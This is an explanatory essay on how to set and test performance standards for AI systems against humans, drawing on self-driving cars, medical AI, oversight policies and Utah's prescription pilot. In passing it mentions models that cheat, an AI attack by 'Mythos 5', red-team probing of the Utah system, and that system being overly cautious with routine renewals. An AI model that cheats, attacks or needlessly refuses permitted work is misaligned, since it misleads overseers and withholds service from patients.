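Part of the disagreement may be psychological. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports that people judge machines by the consequences of their actions but give more weight to intentions when judging other people. This helps explain why a doctor's honest mistake provokes less anger than a machine's, but it doesn't determine how many mistakes a hospital should accept from either.

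### In place of a career, a licence and a reputation

Human fallibility is a good reason not to refuse an AI system simply because it sometimes makes mistakes. It is also a good reason not to require a score close to 100% on a general exam, since no hospital requires that of doctors and a system that passed might still be unfit for the work. But it does not justify accepting from a model the score that would be good enough from a person, because a model's score is not backed by a known set of human abilities, years of observed work and the threat of losing a livelihood, as a person's is.

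Most of the grounds for trusting people have possible substitutes for AI systems. A clinic would need to test directly for abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as noticing that a patient has left out a second drug. The pass mark could follow the driving test, which allows some harmless faults but no dangerous ones. In place of a doctor's first year on the wards, the system would need a period of supervised real work in which someone counted its errors and recorded how serious they were.

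An equivalent licence for an AI system would specify the version and the work it may do, much as a pilot's rating specifies a type of aircraft. The licence would expire unless the system passed regular checks, and a substantial update would require a new one. Some authority would need the power to withdraw the licence from every clinic on the same day, because a flaw found in one copy would be present in all of them. The licence would also have to identify who pays when a patient is harmed.

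Reputation is harder to replace for AI models. A surgeon builds a record over decades, but a model may be obsolete before anyone has seen how its patients fared. The developer's reputation is a poor substitute, since models from the same company can differ widely in how often they cheat. A shared register of incidents would work better. If every clinic had to report serious errors, as doctors must report serious concerns about colleagues, one clinic's report would warn all the others using the same version.

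After an AI system makes a serious mistake, investigators can replay the moment before it to see whether a clearer instruction would have prevented it. In this respect an AI system could offer better evidence than a surgeon, whose fatal mistake nobody can replay. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran almost exactly this test on Mythos 5's attack. A hospital could require the same test after every serious incident and keep the system out of use until it had the result.

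## What does it mean to be as good as a human?

A clinic can use its own doctors' error rate on renewals as the pass mark for an AI system. But "as good as a doctor" is still too vague to test, because it leaves four things unspecified.

When an AI system is tested against doctors, changing any of four choices can turn a pass into a failure. The first is which doctor to compare it with. This could be a typical doctor, the weakest who may still practice, a specialist, or whoever would otherwise handle the request, if anyone would. The second is which outcome to measure, since a system could make fewer wrong decisions than doctors and still put more patients in hospital. The third is the test conditions, because doctors do worse if they see only the form the system saw and not the patient's full record. The last is how much worse the system may be and still pass, because no test can prove that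 two error rates are exactly equal.

### Weak human baselines

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task under the same conditions. Many published baselines don't meet this definition. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated how long the people had, and one stated the resolution of their screens. Someone who glances at a blurry chart for ten seconds will do worse than someone who can study a sharp one, so without these details a reader can't tell whether a model outperformed people who had enough time and a clear image.

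The way researchers combine people's answers also changes the baseline. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language benchmarks, found that some benchmarks averaged the scores of several judges, sometimes paid online workers, while others took a majority vote. Some also tested the researchers who had built the benchmark and called the result expert performance. Suppose three people each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80%, but their majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. A model that scores 85% would beat the average but not the majority vote.

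When people's answers are also the answer key, the test assumes that the people are right, as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out. If 5% of the key is wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that copies the mistakes scores 100%. Utah's finding that clinicians agreed with the prescription system as often as they agreed with each other has this weakness. It shows that the system decides much as clinicians do, but not how often the system and the clinicians are all wrong.

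*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that faults like these left no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, and also made it impossible to claim that people were still better. Models have improved enormously since then, but a comparison with these faults still can't show whether a model outperforms people.

Most of the remedy is disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human comparison, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human test and the model's. If there is no human comparison, they must explain why. A hospital could ask the same questions of a company that says its product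 matches doctors.

### How much worse is "no worse"?

A non-inferiority test checks whether a new option is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose doctors get 2% of renewals wrong and a regulator will tolerate up to 2.5% from an AI system, a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The regulator wants a system that is a full 0.5 points worse to have only a 2.5% chance of passing, and a system that is exactly as good as the doctors to have an 80% chance. If p is the doctors' error rate and m is the margin, the doctors and the system each need:

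cases = 2 × p × (1 − p) × ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ m)²

= 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (2.80 ÷ 0.005)² ≈ 12,300

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. If the doctors made 246 errors in their 12,300 cases, the system could make up to about 263 and pass.

The margin affects the size of the test far more than anything else in the formula, because halving it quadruples the number of cases.

| Margin (percentage points) | Cases in each group | Extra errors allowed per 100,000 renewals |
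|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49,200 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 12,300 | 500 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 770 | 2,000 |

The last row lets a system make twice as many errors as the doctors and still count as non-inferior, which would suit a company in a hurry. With that 2-point margin and 770 cases in each group, a system that gets 3% wrong, 1.5 times the doctors' rate, would pass about a quarter of the time. With 12,300 cases and the same margin, it would pass almost every time, because the larger test would confirm that it was less than 2 points worse. With a margin of 0.5 points, it would almost never pass. A large trial therefore doesn't protect against a generous margin, and a regulator has to ask what patients get, such as a renewal on the day they run out of pills, in return for the extra errors.

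Small losses can also add up. If each new version only has to have an error rate within 0.5 percentage points of the previous version's, four updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 4% even though every version passed its test. Comparing every version with the doctors would prevent this.

Finding no significant difference does not establish non-inferiority, though people often confuse the two. The smaller a study is, the more likely it is to miss a real difference. If doctors made two errors in 100 cases and the system made six, a standard test would find no significant difference, but only because 100 cases are too few to detect a difference of that size.

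As with driverless cars, a system that is clearly better than people needs much less testing. With the same 0.5-point margin, a system that gets only 1.5% of cases wrong would need about 2,700 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of passing.

### The careful and competent driver

British law specifies which human drivers self-driving vehicles should be compared with. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must draw up safety principles for approving these vehicles. The principles must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers," and to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that the careful and competent driver is already a legal benchmark for people's driving.

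The government published its draft principles for comment in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to run until September 9, and the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier offered three possible standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

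The government argues that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Suppose, for illustration, that these drivers account for 10% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful drivers. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A car that crashed 40% less often than average would have a rate of 1.14, which is still worse than a careful driver's. It would have to crash about 47% less often than average to match a careful driver.

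Under the draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. But the draft sets no numerical target. According to the government, British deployments will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, local crash records are patchy, and crash figures arrive too late to help with an approval.

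Approval will therefore depend mainly on behavior, such as spotting hazards early, obeying the rules and adapting to the weather. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt the framework its examiners use for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a neater definition for its own assessments, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter the country's training program for driving examiners. An assessor could measure how well this real group of people drives.

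The British government considers that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. This step from behavior to safety is the weak point. It is a fair assumption about people, but a self-driving car might pass every behavioral check and still crash because of a fault that no examiner would think to look for, since no human driver has ever had it. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to assess the fleet's actual safety every year, though the cars will already be on the road by then.

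### Waymo's record

Waymo has the most evidence on actual crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), its researchers' latest journal article, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The British consultation reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

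*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from outside the company, followed in July 2026. It compared Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

The hard part was deciding what to count as a crash. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact to the federal government, and one reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. By contrast, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that people leave about half of their crashes and a third of their injury crashes unreported.

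Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all the companies that run such vehicles. They removed duplicates, incidents on private property and crashes in which a person had been driving, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver. Those cars had traveled about 50 million miles:

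Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Human drivers: 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The human figure comes from police records for the same cities and years and excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers without a driver.

This result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They read descriptions of 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads. Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate, if they had counted them all, but 88% lower than the human rate if they had counted only the 25 clear cases and dropped every "maybe." There is some reason to trust their judgments, because police involvement was mentioned in 68% of the crashes they coded "yes" across all companies, compared with 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of those coded "no."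 Many of the crashes they counted had no recorded police involvement, so they may have judged the driverless cars harshly.

Waymo's researchers instead handle the mismatch by adding an estimate of the crashes that people don't report. The two approaches give similar results. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo now reports 82% fewer over more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Insurance claims don't depend on police reports, and an analysis of 25.3 million miles using data from Waymo found 92% fewer injury claims.

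Differences between the cities don't explain the gap either. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

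Nobody could also match the streets within each city. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars had an easier job if they kept mostly to slow streets, but no one publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to check. The injury figures also make Waymo look slightly safer, because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside who could be hurt.

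The study provides almost no evidence on whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. They had no fatal crashes in the period, but at the human rate they would have had only about 1.1, and a fleet with that rate would have had none about a third of the time. The study covered 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the 275 million that RAND calculated this kind of test would need.

Streetsblog USA called the human standard far too low in a headline. Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less than people does not make a driverless car "safe," since human crash rates include drunk and aggressive drivers. Waymo took a similar view in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), aiming for a benchmark closer to a safe driver than to people at their worst. Its cars probably meet this stricter standard on the roads where they operate. Careful drivers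 would have to crash less than a third as often as the average to beat a 68% reduction, and in the made-up example above they crashed about half as often.

None of this applies to other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, whose work they would take over. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, but cars from its rival Cruise crashed significantly more often. Most companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

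### AI compared with doctors

Medicine has many more comparisons than driving, but most measure answers to test cases rather than patient outcomes. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of how well generative AI diagnoses illness. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports that the models' average accuracy in this review was 52.1%. They did not differ significantly from non-expert doctors (a gap of 0.6 percentage points), but they were 15.8 points less accurate than experts.

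Whether AI was as good as a doctor therefore depended on which doctors it was compared with. The evidence that the models matched non-experts is also weaker than it sounds. A gap of 0.6 points with a p-value of 0.93 implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the models could have been more than 10 points better or worse than the non-experts. A regulator that allowed a margin of even 5 points could not have approved them on this evidence.

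The average also mixes strong models with weak ones, while a hospital buys one product. Most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way, so nobody could tell how much better prompts would have helped. The paper came out in March 2025, so it includes none of the models that hospitals would consider today. It is no longer good evidence of whether AI is worse than experts.

Comparisons for a single disease can look far more favorable to AI. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment* reviewed 71 studies of a condition that often precedes dementia. Only eight compared AI with doctors directly, and they generally found that AI did as well or better. But the doctors were few and varied. In one study, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time, compared with 41% to 49% for three junior neurologists. Another study used two specialists in brain imaging. Three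 junior doctors are too few to represent the profession, and a memory clinic would want to know how the model compares with its senior staff.

A third study in the review compared an AI program with two family doctors, a neurologist and a geriatrician. The program detected 90.0% of patients with the condition, while the doctors together detected 46.7%. But it correctly cleared only 84.8% of the people without it, compared with the doctors' 91.3%. In a clinic that sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the condition, the program would find 90 of them and the doctors 47, but the program would also raise 137 false alarms to the doctors' 78. A single accuracy figure would not show this tradeoff. Whether 43 more early diagnoses are worth 59 more false alarms depends on what the clinic can do for the people it diagnoses and how much distress a false alarm causes.

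Test conditions can also favor one side. A randomized study compared AMIE, a conversational system built for diagnosis, with 20 primary care doctors in simulated text consultations, and AMIE did better. Such a system communicates only by text, but doctors limited to text can't hear a patient's tone of voice or examine them. The study is therefore good evidence about online chat services but much weaker evidence about in-person clinics.

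### Cancers that screening missed

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening avoided most of these problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Because these are diagnosed cancers, the outcome doesn't depend on whether a panel of radiologists agrees with the AI.

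The trial also compared AI-supported screening with the ordinary screening participants would otherwise have had, in which two breast radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the program gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with AI, and does not show that the program could read scans alone.

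HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the double-reading group, which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, standard screening found 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported screening found significantly more. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the AI group's extra detections did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group also had fewer scans to read.

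The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With so few cases, the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI-supported screening is not much worse, but not that it prevents interval cancers. This conclusion depends on the margin, because the same result would have failed a test that allowed an increase of only 10%. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of more than 100,000 women could not have supported a very strict margin.

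Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider adopting the method. That seems reasonable, since the method also saves the time of specialists who are in short supply. A result this uncertain would be a poor reason to adopt a method with no other advantage.

### How much better must a machine be?

Being as good as people might not be enough. After the IIHS study came out, GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that society had expected driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands. On this view, every year spent waiting for a nearly perfect car brings deaths that a merely better one would have prevented.

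Suppose human taxi drivers in some country are involved in 100 deaths a year. Driverless taxis that are 20% safer are ready now, and in five years they will be 80% safer. Replacing all the taxis now would save 20 lives a year for five years, or 100 in total. The country would still switch to the better cars when they were ready, so waiting would have no benefit.

The calculation changes if early release delays the better cars. Suppose a shocking crash turns the public against the technology and development stops for two years, while the first cars stay on the road. The country then saves 20 lives a year instead of 80, so over the two years it loses 120, more than the 100 it gained by starting early. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that did shut down whole programs, one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another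 vehicle had hit. The dispute is therefore partly about facts. Someone who favors early release has to think that cars will improve faster on the road than off it, and that the public will tolerate their crashes in the meantime.

In the British consultation, some respondents thought that matching careful and competent drivers was an unambitious goal for machines that never get tired. Others, particularly in the industry, answered that nobody has defined a higher standard or can measure one, and that requiring one would delay the benefits. The government sided with the second group.

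It also had evidence about public opinion. In workshops held for the government, people moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was above average. The research group DG Cities found that an even higher standard could significantly increase support for the vehicles.

It can be rational to demand that a car be safer than the average driver. In the earlier made-up example, careful drivers had a crash rate of 1 and the average was 1.9. A car with a rate of 1.5 would crash 21% less often than average, but a careful driver who switched to it would be 50% more likely to crash. Someone who usually drives home drunk would be far safer in it. Whether such a car saves lives therefore depends on whose driving it replaces. This makes whoever would otherwise drive a better comparison than an average, at least when it is possible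 to find out who that is.

The number of crashes also depends on how much the cars are used. Waymo's 68% reduction is per mile. If cheap driverless taxis tripled the total miles driven, because people traveled more or the taxis drove around empty, there would be almost as many crashes as before.

### Fewer victims, but different ones

A machine that outperforms people on average can still make some people worse off. If human drivers in a city killed 80 people in cars and 20 on foot each year, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each, switching to driverless cars would cut total deaths by 40% but raise pedestrian deaths by half, even though pedestrians may never have wanted the cars.

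Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In the IIHS study, they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Being rear-ended made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers'. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. The method doesn't require mileage figures, so it works for companies that keep theirs secret. But it can't show whether a type of crash has become more common, because that type's share also grows when other types become rarer.

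The IIHS figures include too few cyclist crashes to settle the question for cyclists. Waymo had three, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's own study is more reassuring, since it found an 82% reduction in crashes that injured cyclists. A regulator who looked only at the overall 68% figure would not have known to check the results for cyclists.

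Forbidding any increase in risk for anyone would be too strict, because almost every change to roads or hospitals leaves somebody worse off. The British draft forbids only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users, but does not define a threshold. To apply the rule, the government would need results for each group, which requires larger studies for smaller groups. Halving a group's share of miles or patients roughly doubles the size of the study needed to detect the same change in its risk.

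In the MASAI trial, the improvement in finding cancers was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. Women whom the program scored as low risk had the most to lose, because only one radiologist read their scans. If that score was wrong, a woman lost the second reader who might have caught the cancer. The overall rate of interval cancers includes these women, but a hospital that adopts the method should also count their missed cancers separately.

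## Can supervision and staged release make up for what tests miss?

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the program's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan. This rule is an example of an oversight policy, which specifies when a person must review a system's output or take over. A good policy can make an unreliable system safe enough to use, because an error does no harm if someone catches it in time.

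Suppose an AI system gets 5% of prescription renewals wrong. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor before anything goes to the pharmacy, and these cases include 80% of its errors. The doctors catch 90% of the errors they see. Then:

errors that reach patients = 5% × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 1.4%

Supervision stops 72% of the errors in this example, but the assumptions behind that figure are optimistic. The system has to flag its doubtful answers, and most models' stated confidence is a poor guide to which ones those are. The doctors also have to judge each case for themselves. If they tend to assume the system is right, far more errors get through.

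| Oversight policy | Errors a doctor sees | Errors the doctor catches, of those seen | Renewals that reach patients with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful cases, careful doctors | 80% | 90% | 1.4% |
| Doubtful cases, doctors who often defer | 80% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Doubtful cases, doctors who usually defer | 80% | 20% | 4.2% |
| A random tenth of cases, careful doctors | 10% | 90% | 4.55% |
| Every case, careful doctors | 100% | 90% | 0.5% |

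Reviewing every case lets the fewest errors through but saves the doctors little time. It can also create errors. If the doctors wrongly changed 1% of the correct renewals, they would introduce errors in 0.95% of all cases, almost twice as many as they let through.

### How much review is enough?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of arithmetic into a deployment test. Its method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), searches for the cheapest oversight policy that makes the people and the AI agent together reliable enough for a particular job.

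They tried it on audits of hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the relevant test results, apply the clinical standard, give a verdict and state its confidence. The oversight policy was a confidence cutoff. The hospital would accept any verdict above the cutoff and send the rest to a clinician, so that:

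reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Testers first run the agent on a set of representative cases and record its verdicts and confidence. They compare cutoffs on some of these cases and choose the cheapest one that meets the reliability target. They then freeze that policy and test it on cases they didn't use to choose it. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence limit for its reliability on these fresh cases is at or above the target. If it fails, the testers must not adjust the cutoff and try again on the same cases, because they could keep adjusting until a policy passed by luck.

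Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of review. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 cases right, and reviewers resolve 95% of the cases they receive. One agent's 30 least confident verdicts include 15 of its 20 errors. If the hospital reviews those 30, reviewers resolve 28.5 of them on average, and 65 of the 70 unreviewed verdicts are right, so overall reliability is 93.5%. The other agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so the hospital would have to review 90 cases to reach the same figure.

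Chatrath and colleagues found a real difference of this kind when they tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its verdicts, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, a hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would pay for 960 more reviews.

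A target of 76% allows almost one verdict in four to be wrong. That might be tolerable for a first pass through old records, but not for prescribing drugs. A stricter target would need a much larger test. Even if all 750 cases had been fresh and every final verdict right, the result would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 0.4%, or one in 250. The lead researchers work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so benefits if companies decide that benchmarks are not enough.

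The reviewers' success rate is the weakest part of the calculation. READY lets testers assume this rate instead of measuring it, but the result then holds only under that assumption. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the rate may change with the cutoff, because some policies send reviewers only the hardest cases. They suggest reporting the lowest success rate at which the policy would still qualify. A hospital could then check whether its own clinicians reach that rate when they can see the agent's verdict.

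### Nurses with a wrong prediction in front of them

An experiment at Ohio State University measured how a machine's predictions affect the people who see them. Morey, Rayo and Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine*, and the university summarized it in *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). In a simulated remote-monitoring task, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

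Every participant saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes pointing out relevant data, or both. The more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which suggests that participants became more worried about the wrong patients.

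The notes hardly helped, even when they highlighted data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away." This is a problem for hospitals that rely on explanations to keep staff alert.

Most of the participants were students and none had a real patient's life in their hands, so experienced nurses on a ward might resist a wrong prediction better. But the experiment shows why an AI system's accuracy when tested alone can't establish how well a hospital will do with it. In a made-up example, nurses judge 80% of cases correctly by themselves, 95% when they see a correct prediction and 40% when they see a wrong one. With a program that is right 90% of the time, they would be right in:

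0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 40% = 89.5% of cases

The program improves the average by almost ten points, but in the cases it gets wrong, nurses do half as well as they would without it. If those cases are mostly one rare kind of emergency, the hospital has made that emergency more dangerous. Nobody would discover this by testing the program alone or by testing the nurses only with good predictions.

Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together, using AI predictions that range from good to poor. So a promise that a nurse will check every alert carries little weight in an approval decision until someone has shown nurses wrong alerts and counted how many they reject.

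### Utah reduces supervision in stages

Staged approval starts with heavy supervision and relaxes it as evidence accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the length of each phase of the state's prescription pilot. Doctors review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, then check a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

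If the first 250 cases produced no harmful renewal, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful renewals below 1.2%. But that rate is an average across 192 drugs, with little more than one case per drug. A system could pass by handling allergy tablets and vitamins well, without anyone learning how it handles blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

Fortune (2026) described a stricter rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so if these are the categories, doctors would check 2,250 renewals in advance. This design is better because a good record with one class of drug would no longer count toward another.

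The agreement is vaguer about the conditions for reducing review than about the numbers of patients. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how satisfied customers are. It doesn't set a pass mark for any of these. The company and the state must decide whether 95% agreement, for example, would be enough to move to the next phase.

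Once doctors review only a sample, rare errors become hard to find. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous. A 10% sample would include a dangerous renewal once every ten months on average, and a 5% sample once every 20 months. The doctor would still have to recognize the danger.

Utah has at least not rushed. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave in a separate test had found potential vulnerabilities. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, although the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. The head of the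 state's AI office told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the system had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. Safety concerns had also led to the removal of several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the latest figures, from data that journalists obtained from the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. A system that completes only about a quarter of requests may be safe, but it doesn't yet save doctors much work.

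Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. In 13 renewals, the reviewers raised safety concerns and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. The rate of such cases depends on how many renewals they reviewed. It would be 0.6% if they reviewed 2,317 and 2.2% if they reviewed 600. The pilot also has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many renewals by busy doctors would have raised the same concerns.

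Agreement rates need careful reading. Fortune also reported the company's claim that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, that figure is how often treatment plans aligned in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The diagnoses matched in only 81% of those consultations, and the study did not measure prescription renewals. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement with reviewers cannot by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently.

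Doctors and the system may agree because both lack the same information. Patients need blood tests to take thyroid hormone and some heart-failure drugs safely. In a JAMA Internal Medicine article that Nonalgorithmic summarizes, Jaiswal and colleagues note that public documents don't show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. It asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but patients may not know. If the reviewing doctors see only the patient's answers, they will miss the same problems as the system, and the agreement rate will still be high.

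The state is nevertheless extending the approach. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Slides from the State of Utah list a "digital residency" as one longer-term option, in which the state would monitor AI systems much as hospitals supervise new doctors. Outside evaluators would remove one weakness of the first pilot, in which the company's own doctors produced the early results.

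### Changes after approval

Approved systems usually change, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

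Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, such a plan for an AI device should describe each change the company intends to make and how it will develop, test and introduce it, including the performance the new version must reach. The plan should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

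For example, a company might plan to retrain a program that reads chest scans on images from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumors than the original. This has the same advantage as freezing the policy in READY, because the company fixes the test before it knows the result. Planning changes is harder for a product that runs on another company's language model, because the device maker may not know when the next model will come out or how it will differ. The device maker could stay with one dated version and repeat all the tests before switching, but only if the model's developer keeps that version available.

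The European Union's AI Act regulates supervision and performance separately. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Participants in the Ohio State experiment followed the prediction even though data on the screen contradicted it, so a warning about automation bias would be weak evidence that a company had made oversight effective.

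Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and a system that keeps learning after release must be designed to limit the risk that its biased outputs will distort later ones. Neither article sets a numerical threshold, since the appropriate level for sorting job applications would differ from the one for detecting cancer.

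The Act originally set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

### Making the whole case

A regulator may have benchmark scores, a trial with nurses, a supervision plan and a list of safeguards, and still not know whether together they show that the system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed.

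A clinic that wanted to let an AI system work without a doctor's approval might start with a precise claim, such as that the system will issue a harmful renewal in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases when it renews any of 20 named blood-pressure drugs for adults. Its evidence might be 3,000 renewals that doctors had checked without finding a harmful one. To argue that this evidence supports the claim, the clinic would have to establish that future patients will resemble those in the test, that it will use the same version of the system, and that the doctors would have noticed a harmful renewal.

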